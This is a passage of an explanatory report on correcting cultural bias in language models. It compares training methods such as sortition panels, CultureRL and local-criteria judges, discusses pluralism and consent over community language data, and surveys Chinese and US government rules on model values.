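where k is the number of seats, π_i is person i's chance of selection, and L_i measures how badly the model fits that person's choices. Each person counts according to that chance, however many answers they rated.

Sana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 3,000 questions. The questions were based on a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed those principles. For the largest model, training on the panel beat training on all the participants equally in 61.8% of comparisons. Training on all the participants with unequal weights beat equal weighting in only 52.0%.

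Representativeness alone can hardly explain why the panel did so much better, because both methods aim at the same balance of people. The panel supplied a tenth as many preference pairs, but every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each pair about ten times as often. When the researchers trained the panel's model for fewer steps, the methods ranked in the same order, but some of the gaps shrank a little. The draw may also have produced an unusually good panel. The 52.0% figure is probably a better guide to how much representativeness contributes.

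The panel was also meant to represent the United States, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the American part of the study. A lottery cannot make up for people missing from the pool. Hindus are about 15% of the world's population, so a panel of 145 that represented the world would need about 22 of them, but PRISM has only five. A lottery also cannot help if all the answers annotators see express the same values.

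### Judges that write local criteria first

Some reward models respond more to a culture's name than to the facts in an answer. Zhang and colleagues built the CARB benchmark to test for this and also propose a remedy, Think-as-Locals. A language model acting as a judge writes down what people in the relevant culture would look for, then chooses between two answers. Before comparing wedding plans for Dhaka, for example, it might write that a good plan should include the turmeric ceremony and say who hosts the reception.

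The judge learns this through reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The second is based on how much the judge's criteria raise the log-probability of the correct choice. If they raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the second reward is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. Criteria that sound local but do not help the judge decide therefore add no reward.

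On CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, the method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 62.6% to 78.8%. The far larger Qwen3-235B, without this training, scored 76.0%. The trained judge also responded more to changes in cultural facts and less to changes in wording.

Most of the gain probably comes from the training data, because an existing method for training judges to reason reached 75.5% after the researchers retrained it on the same data. Think-as-Locals itself may therefore account for about 3 of the 16 points. The criteria are also useful because people from the culture can read them and point out mistakes, which they can't do with a single score.

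### Rewarding agreement with a survey

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a chatbot directly for following a country's norms. They chose 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ and sorted them into eight topics. They then turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. During training, the chatbot answers a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with the country's statements on the nearest topic. The reward is +1 if the answer supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

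They trained Qwen2.5-3B for nine countries, including Bangladesh, Iraq, Germany and the United States. This table gives the averages for a single model trained on all nine and for three alternatives.

| Method | Match with World Values Survey (%) | Distance from Hofstede scores | Content moderation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Survey statements in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
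| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

The Hofstede scores come from a different survey, which rates countries on six cultural dimensions. A smaller distance is better. In the moderation test, the model has to detect offensive language, hate speech and bias in each country's language. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where higher is better.

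The first column is the weakest evidence because the same survey supplied both the reward and the test. Zhao and colleagues also compared longer answers, but they gave GPT-4o the same survey statements to judge them with. The moderation test is more independent. CultureRL's average on that test rose by 7 points, although China accounted for much of the rise and Bangladesh's score fell slightly.

Training a model to support a country's most common answer could also lead it to treat that answer as true of everyone there. For example, when asked whether work is the main part of life, the version trained for Turkey replied that Turkish culture puts a strong emphasis on hard work, which contributes to a person's dignity. The reply follows the survey, but it describes Turks in general when the user may have wanted advice.

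### Telling a reward model what the user values

Developers could avoid training a model for every culture if one reward model could follow a description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users. Each had a preferred style, such as brief and warm, and a set of values taken from a real respondent to the World Values Survey. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both, and six reward models and AI judges had to pick the answer in each pair that suited the user.

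The full description of a user contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full description in the prompt, the best judges chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only items that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions. The drop is still informative because the items were the same in both cases. The judges could apply a value when given only the relevant statements, but often failed to find it in a long profile. A wedding-planning assistant that stores a full user profile might therefore work better if its prompt included only the details relevant to weddings.

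When not told whether values or style mattered more, the judges also chose the answer in the user's preferred style more often than the one that matched the user's values, by 33 percentage points. A religious user who likes short answers could therefore receive a short, secular message of comfort. Without any description of the user, the judges favoured secular answers.

### Naming the user's country

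The easiest correction is to tell the chatbot where the user lives. When Tao and colleagues tried this in 2024, the later GPT models' answers moved closer to survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, the answers came no closer or moved further away.

Later studies help explain when the method fails. Arora et al. and Veselovsky et al. found that naming a place in the prompt can widen the gap between cultures and make stories more stereotyped. It can also have little effect. When Czolgowski and Iyasele prompted a Qwen model to answer as a Chinese person, it still mostly rated the importance of God at 7 or 8.

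Adding more cultural detail to the prompt can also interfere with other tasks. In the CultureRL study, putting relevant survey statements in the prompt improved the average match with the survey by less than 3 points and lowered the moderation score in all nine countries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the statements gave the model conflicting cues about what to flag. Developers who add cultural instructions for one purpose should therefore check how the instructions affect the chatbot's other tasks.

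### Matching the method to the fault

No method repairs all four failures, and several repair one at the expense of another.

| Method | Repairs best | Leaves or worsens | Overlap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text and prompts | Coverage | The default, unless the example answers are local too | Varies by project |
| Regional models | Coverage of a language | Default values | Little |
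| Culture tags | Steerability, and association to some extent | Coverage | Two tests supplied examples for the tagger |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Steerability, for some target groups | The match with other groups | Same survey, different questions |
| SCPO | A reward model's steerability, slightly | Strong local disagreements | PRISM for both, plus one separate test |
| Sortition | The default, slightly | Answers that nobody offered | Separate, but both aimed at the US |
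| Think-as-Locals | A judge's steerability | Coverage | Partly the same team's data |
| CultureRL | Stated values for a chosen country | Association, possibly | Same survey, plus two separate tests |
| Naming the country | The default | Association and coverage | No training |

The overlap matters because success on one proxy may not carry over to another. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the model with ordinary fine-tuning could pick the most common Iraqi and Turkish answers to survey questions, but when asked about the same subjects in an open conversation, it gave general replies that fitted no particular country. A developer who had tested it only on the survey would have missed this failure.

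Once test prompts have shown which fault the wedding chatbot has, the developer has fewer corrections to choose from. For a one-sided default, the developer can pass on the user's location automatically or fine-tune the model to ask where the wedding will be. For poor steerability, culture tags or a better judge are more promising. For a coverage gap, somebody has to write the customs down. The remedies for skewed associations are the least tested. BBQ is the only measure of a model's own stereotypes in these results, and it would not detect a model that puts a palace and an elephant in every Indian wedding.

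## Tradeoffs: majority norms, minority members, shared standards and consent

Several of these corrections are based on the idea that a chatbot should match the values of its user's culture. CultureRL, for example, rewards a model for agreeing with the most common survey answer in a country. This aim is attractive when the model would otherwise suggest an American wedding to a couple in Dhaka, but it is harder to defend when a user disagrees with most people in the country, or when most people there are wrong about a fact.

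### The argument for matching

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should get answers that reflect their own community's values.
2. A user's country or language identifies that community.
3. Surveys reveal what the community values.
4. A model should therefore match the survey answers for the user's country or language.

The case for serving people according to their own community's values starts from the fact that no model is neutral. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) say that language models usually lean male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. They argue that a model with one fixed outlook fails people who don't share it.

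But many of a community's values concern how its members should treat each other. Norms about marriage or obedience require some people to give way to others, so an answer that reflects those norms may serve the parents at the expense of the daughter who asked. She has a better claim to decide for herself than either her community or a company in California, though defenders of matching can rightly reply that the company's claim is no better than the community's. The premise is more defensible if it is that people should be able to get answers that reflect their *own* values, with the community's values used as evidence of what those might be.

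A user's country is a good guide to their practical needs. Anyone in Spain, for example, needs the number 112 in an emergency. Country is a poor guide to values, because people within a country differ so much, and a user's language may not even identify their country, since languages such as French are spoken in many. Developers still have to assume something, and a rough guess is better than none as long as users can see it and change it.

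Surveys have an advantage over web text and small groups of annotators because they use representative samples, but their questions can miss how people would treat someone in a particular situation. The World Values Survey has a question about whether divorce can be justified, but not about what to say to a friend who is getting divorced, and many people who disapprove of divorce would still help a sister through one. Researchers can partly address this by asking people to judge replies directly, as Zhang and colleagues did when they had 15,000 people choose between chatbot answers. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's answers with the full distribution of opinion in a group, because an average hides disagreement.

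Even if all three premises held, it would be unclear what "match" means. It could mean that a model has accurate information about a community's values, describes them to users, or applies them in its own answers. For example, a chatbot can tell a user that most of the neighbours would object to something without objecting itself. The premises support the first two meanings much more strongly than the third.

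### Taste, norm, right and fact

How far a model should adapt also depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What the user's culture should change |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | What food should we serve at the wedding? | Most of the answer |
| Norm | How much cash should a guest give? | The answer, though the user may choose to ignore the custom |
| Right | Can my parents make me marry him? | The legal and practical advice, but not whether her consent matters |
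| Fact | Which army crossed the border first? | How much background to give, but not the answer |

The person who claims a right against a custom is often a member of the culture in question, which weakens the objection some people would raise that rights are merely one culture's values. A woman in Dhaka who refuses a marriage is as Bangladeshi as the relatives who arranged it. Still, cultures do disagree about which rights exist, and a developer who treats every American opinion as a right would bring back the one-sided default.

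Dhingra similarly asks whether variety in a model's answers is good or bad for a given purpose. Variety in factual answers usually means errors, while variety in how a model portrays people prevents erasure. One prompt can call for both consistency and variety. If a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same for everyone, but the answer should include a wide range of treatments. A question about wedding dowries in Bangladesh also concerns both custom and law, because dowry is illegal there.

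A gay man in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality might ask a chatbot whether to tell his parents that he has a boyfriend. A model trained to agree with the national majority would tell him that the relationship is wrong. A model with an American default might encourage him to be open about it, which could get him thrown out of his home or reported to the police. A helpful answer requires detailed knowledge of his country, including the law, how families tend to react and where he could safely find support, but it does not require agreeing with the majority that homosexuality is wrong.

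He may also be devout and want an answer that takes his religion seriously. A developer could make exceptions for users who say they are gay, but then he would have to tell a company that he is gay, and the authorities might demand its records. The safer rule is for the model not to condemn gay people, whoever is asking.

Suppose a Bangladeshi woman who works in Milan asks a model, in Italian, her second language, how to arrange care for her ageing father. Her language and location suggest an answer based on Italian benefits, which would be right if he lives with her but wrong if he is still in Dhaka. Her language and location also don't show whether she would consider a care home. She may hold the views she grew up with, have adopted Italian ones, or have moved partly to escape her family's expectations. Mistakes in her Italian might show that she is a migrant, but not which of these is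 true. The model would do better to set out the options and ask where her father lives.

Suppose two neighbouring countries fought a war, and most people in each believe that the other side attacked first. A model that matched its users' beliefs would give contradictory answers in the two languages, at least one of them false. It should instead give both groups the same account of the evidence, including any real doubt, and mention that people in the two countries disagree. Who was to blame is a different question, because the answer depends partly on what people think justifies a war. A model can report that disagreement and still address the factual question of who attacked first.

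### Three forms of pluralism

A developer can build a model that represents several sets of values instead of matching one majority. Sorensen and colleagues call this pluralism and define three forms. In their notation, M is a model, x is a question and y is an answer.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer, so M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political views that the public considers acceptable.
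- *Steerable pluralism*: the model gives an answer M(x, a) that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute, a, such as a culture, a religion or a school of thought.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population, G, would. In symbols, P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

Suppose a user asks, "Should my parents have a say in whom I marry?" and 60% of people in the user's country would answer yes. An Overton pluralistic model would lay out the main positions. A steerable one would answer from a Catholic viewpoint if the user asked for that. A distributional one would say yes in 60% of conversations and no in 40%.

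The Overton form makes answers longer and risks false balance, in which a weak view gets the same space as a strong one. Somebody also has to decide what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". By that definition, a popular falsehood about who started a war could count as reasonable, and so could the view that the gay user's relationship is wrong. The definition allows extra restrictions, such as safety rules, but then the developer decides which views to exclude. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that this is difficult for models.

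Presenting a range of views may be starting to require less compute. An earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present the range of views directly.

Most work on cultural bias pursues steerable pluralism. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization this way. This approach gives users short answers that suit them, but they may never see a view they didn't ask for. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to refuse, such as those that promote hatred. If they define an attribute too broadly, the model may reduce a varied group to a single type.

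Distributional pluralism reproduces a population's opinions in proportion, including the harmful ones. Suppose 80% of people in the gay user's country disapprove of homosexuality, and he raises the subject in five separate conversations. The chance that at least one reply will condemn him is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. In a country where only 20% disapprove, it would still be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This form of pluralism also requires the developer to choose a population, and it isn't clear which one would be right for a chatbot with users all over the world.

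Matching a population's distribution of opinions makes more sense for researchers who want to simulate that population, for example to test a survey before sending it to real people. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard post-training makes models worse at this. That is a serious fault in a model used to simulate an electorate, but a chatbot that gives advice has little reason to choose its answers at random in proportion to public opinion.

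The three forms can work together. For example, a wedding planner could adapt to the customs a user names and lay out several views if the user asks about parents' consent. None of the forms is well suited to factual questions that the evidence has already settled.

### Guessing who the user is

Steering is simplest when users say what they want. Often they don't, and a chatbot that adapts anyway has to guess their preferences from a name, a location or a way of writing.

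Suppose a chatbot decides that certain bereaved users belong to a religious community, and it is right about 80% of them. In that community 70% of people want religious comfort, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the chatbot offers religious comfort to all the users it has picked out, the share who get what they want is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

So 38% get the wrong kind of reply. Perfect guesses about membership would only reduce this to 30%, because the remaining errors come from differences within the community. These errors also affect the same people each time. A secular member of the community would get the wrong kind of comfort after every loss, and this would happen more reliably as the chatbot got better at recognising the community.

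A correct guess can stereotype too. If a user called Fatima asks for dinner ideas and gets only Middle Eastern recipes, the model has stereotyped her by her name, even if she likes all of them. Dhingra cites research finding that model-generated text about minority groups was more predictable than other text, which makes the people in it seem more alike. Sorensen and colleagues recommend testing combinations of attributes, because a young Muslim doctor in Dhaka may have little in common with the model's portrayal of a "Bangladeshi".

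Dhingra also warns that adapting recommendations too closely to a person's known tastes can narrow what that person sees, and that a model that learns a user's beliefs may start to agree with them. The migrant in Milan could therefore get an assistant that becomes steadily more "Bangladeshi" or more "Italian" depending on her first few questions.

A model can avoid most wrong guesses about a user's background by asking, but users would soon tire of a chatbot that asked before every recipe. For low-stakes questions, it can state its assumption in the answer, for example by opening a wedding plan with "If the wedding is in Dhaka", and the user can correct it in a few words. A wrong guess about an emergency number is dangerous, so the model should name the country each number belongs to.

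### Whose language it is

Better coverage can benefit the people covered, but it can also mean that a company takes a community's language without asking and sells the result. Māori organisations in New Zealand have raised this objection. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the country's far north, turned down companies that wanted its recordings. In McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*, Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona recalls how colonisers suppressed the Māori language and objects to the idea that they would "turn around and sell it back to us".

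Te Hiku built its own speech recognition software instead. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech recorded over more than 30 years. According to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership. Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the software is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by large international companies.

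Te Hiku controls its tools through a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, which forbids using them for surveillance or discrimination. Users of its API must sign a binding agreement that also bars them from building collections of Māori text or mining Māori data. An ordinary open licence, by contrast, lets anyone copy the material for nearly any purpose.

It is unclear whose consent counts. Under most privacy law, each person decides about their own data. In The Spinoff, a Māori interviewee named Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a *Pākehā* (European New Zealander) idea and says that information about a family or tribe is collective. On that view, a tribal story could not be released just because one speaker had signed a consent form or someone had posted it on a public website. But under collective control, the people who speak for a tribe may refuse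 a use that many of its members want.

Te Hiku's approach also has a drawback for Māori people who use general chatbots. If companies respect the licence, those chatbots will have less Māori text to learn from and will give worse answers in Māori. Te Hiku's success doesn't show that communities could fill the gap themselves. At about 9,000 words an hour, 1,000 hours of speech contain about 9 million words, which is enough to help train a good speech recogniser but far too little to pre-train a large language model.

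*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment that the Gates Foundation published in 2026, tries to combine openness with control. Its goal is that within five years, 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models under-represent will be able to use AI in their own language and voice. The partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and research groups such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India. They plan to build shared datasets under open licences, create tests to track progress, and turn the data into working tools. They also promise to protect privacy, consent and "data sovereignty" (a community's authority over data about itself).

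These promises can conflict. Once a dataset is released under an open licence, its community can't easily stop a company from selling products trained on it, or recall the copies if the community changes its mind. Under the commitment, partners will make "non-proprietary" data open, which seems to let communities keep their own data under stricter terms, but it does not specify who decides when the aims conflict. It also measures success by whether people can use AI tools in their language, so a chatbot that spoke fluent Yoruba but assumed American customs would meet that goal.

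### Governments and model values

Governments also limit the values that models express. China does this by regulating services open to the public, while the American federal government has so far done it through its purchasing.

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion, and it covers several stages of training:

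- *Sources.* Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source at all.
- *Filtering.* Providers must also filter all remaining training data.
- *Annotators.* People who label data must have training in the relevant laws and pass an assessment.
- *Answers.* At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. Providers must refuse obviously extreme questions, or ones that invite illegal content, and answer all others.

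The rule about sources could reduce coverage a good deal. If 6,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts broke the rules, a provider would also have to give up the other 94,000. A draft of a related standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an idea of what the rules target. Its list of risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", followed by discriminatory content.

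The 2025 standard also requires providers to make answers fit common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", and treats this as part of accuracy. That makes fact harder to distinguish from majority opinion. When asked about the disputed war, a model could meet the requirement by repeating what most people in China believe. CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

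China is actively enforcing its rules on AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report from the state news agency, says a national campaign has removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and penalised over 49,000 accounts. The regulator says the companies behind leading chatbots, including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, have tightened their review of training data and answers. The campaign's stated targets are false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so the figures are little evidence of how strictly officials police political values.

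*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model answers factual questions truthfully and indicates when the answer is uncertain. *Ideological neutrality* means it does not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not restrict models that companies sell to the public.

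One complaint in the order identifies a real confusion between the kinds of question in the table above. An image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developers had trained it to show diverse people. Variety makes sense in a picture of "a doctor" but not in a picture of a historical figure. However, the order's idea of neutrality is not itself neutral. It counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although whether they exist and how much they matter are partly factual questions. Under that standard, a model might count as biased for mentioning evidence of discrimination unasked, while another standard would treat leaving it out as bias.

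The detailed guidance, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in December 2025, is milder. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) omits the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears only in the order's title, though the White House's AI adviser David Sacks had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model or its data, and give staff a way to report biased answers. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

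Agencies can ask for more, including the results of political bias tests, details of any training outside the United States, and any changes a vendor made to comply with another government's rules. A company that adapted a model to China's standard might therefore have to explain those changes to an American agency.

Federal buyers have since taken different approaches. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. One complaint was about the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the phrase and the ban on building in partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new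 contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time.

The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. In a memo dated 20 October, its head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and gave buyers template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The guidance lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase.

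Cultural adaptation fits these American rules fairly well when the user requests it, because the order allows judgements that a user's prompt calls for. Default behaviour is harder to classify. If a federal employee tells a chatbot about a death in the family and it offers secular comfort, a tester could call the reply neutral or say it favours secular values, and religious comfort would raise the same question.
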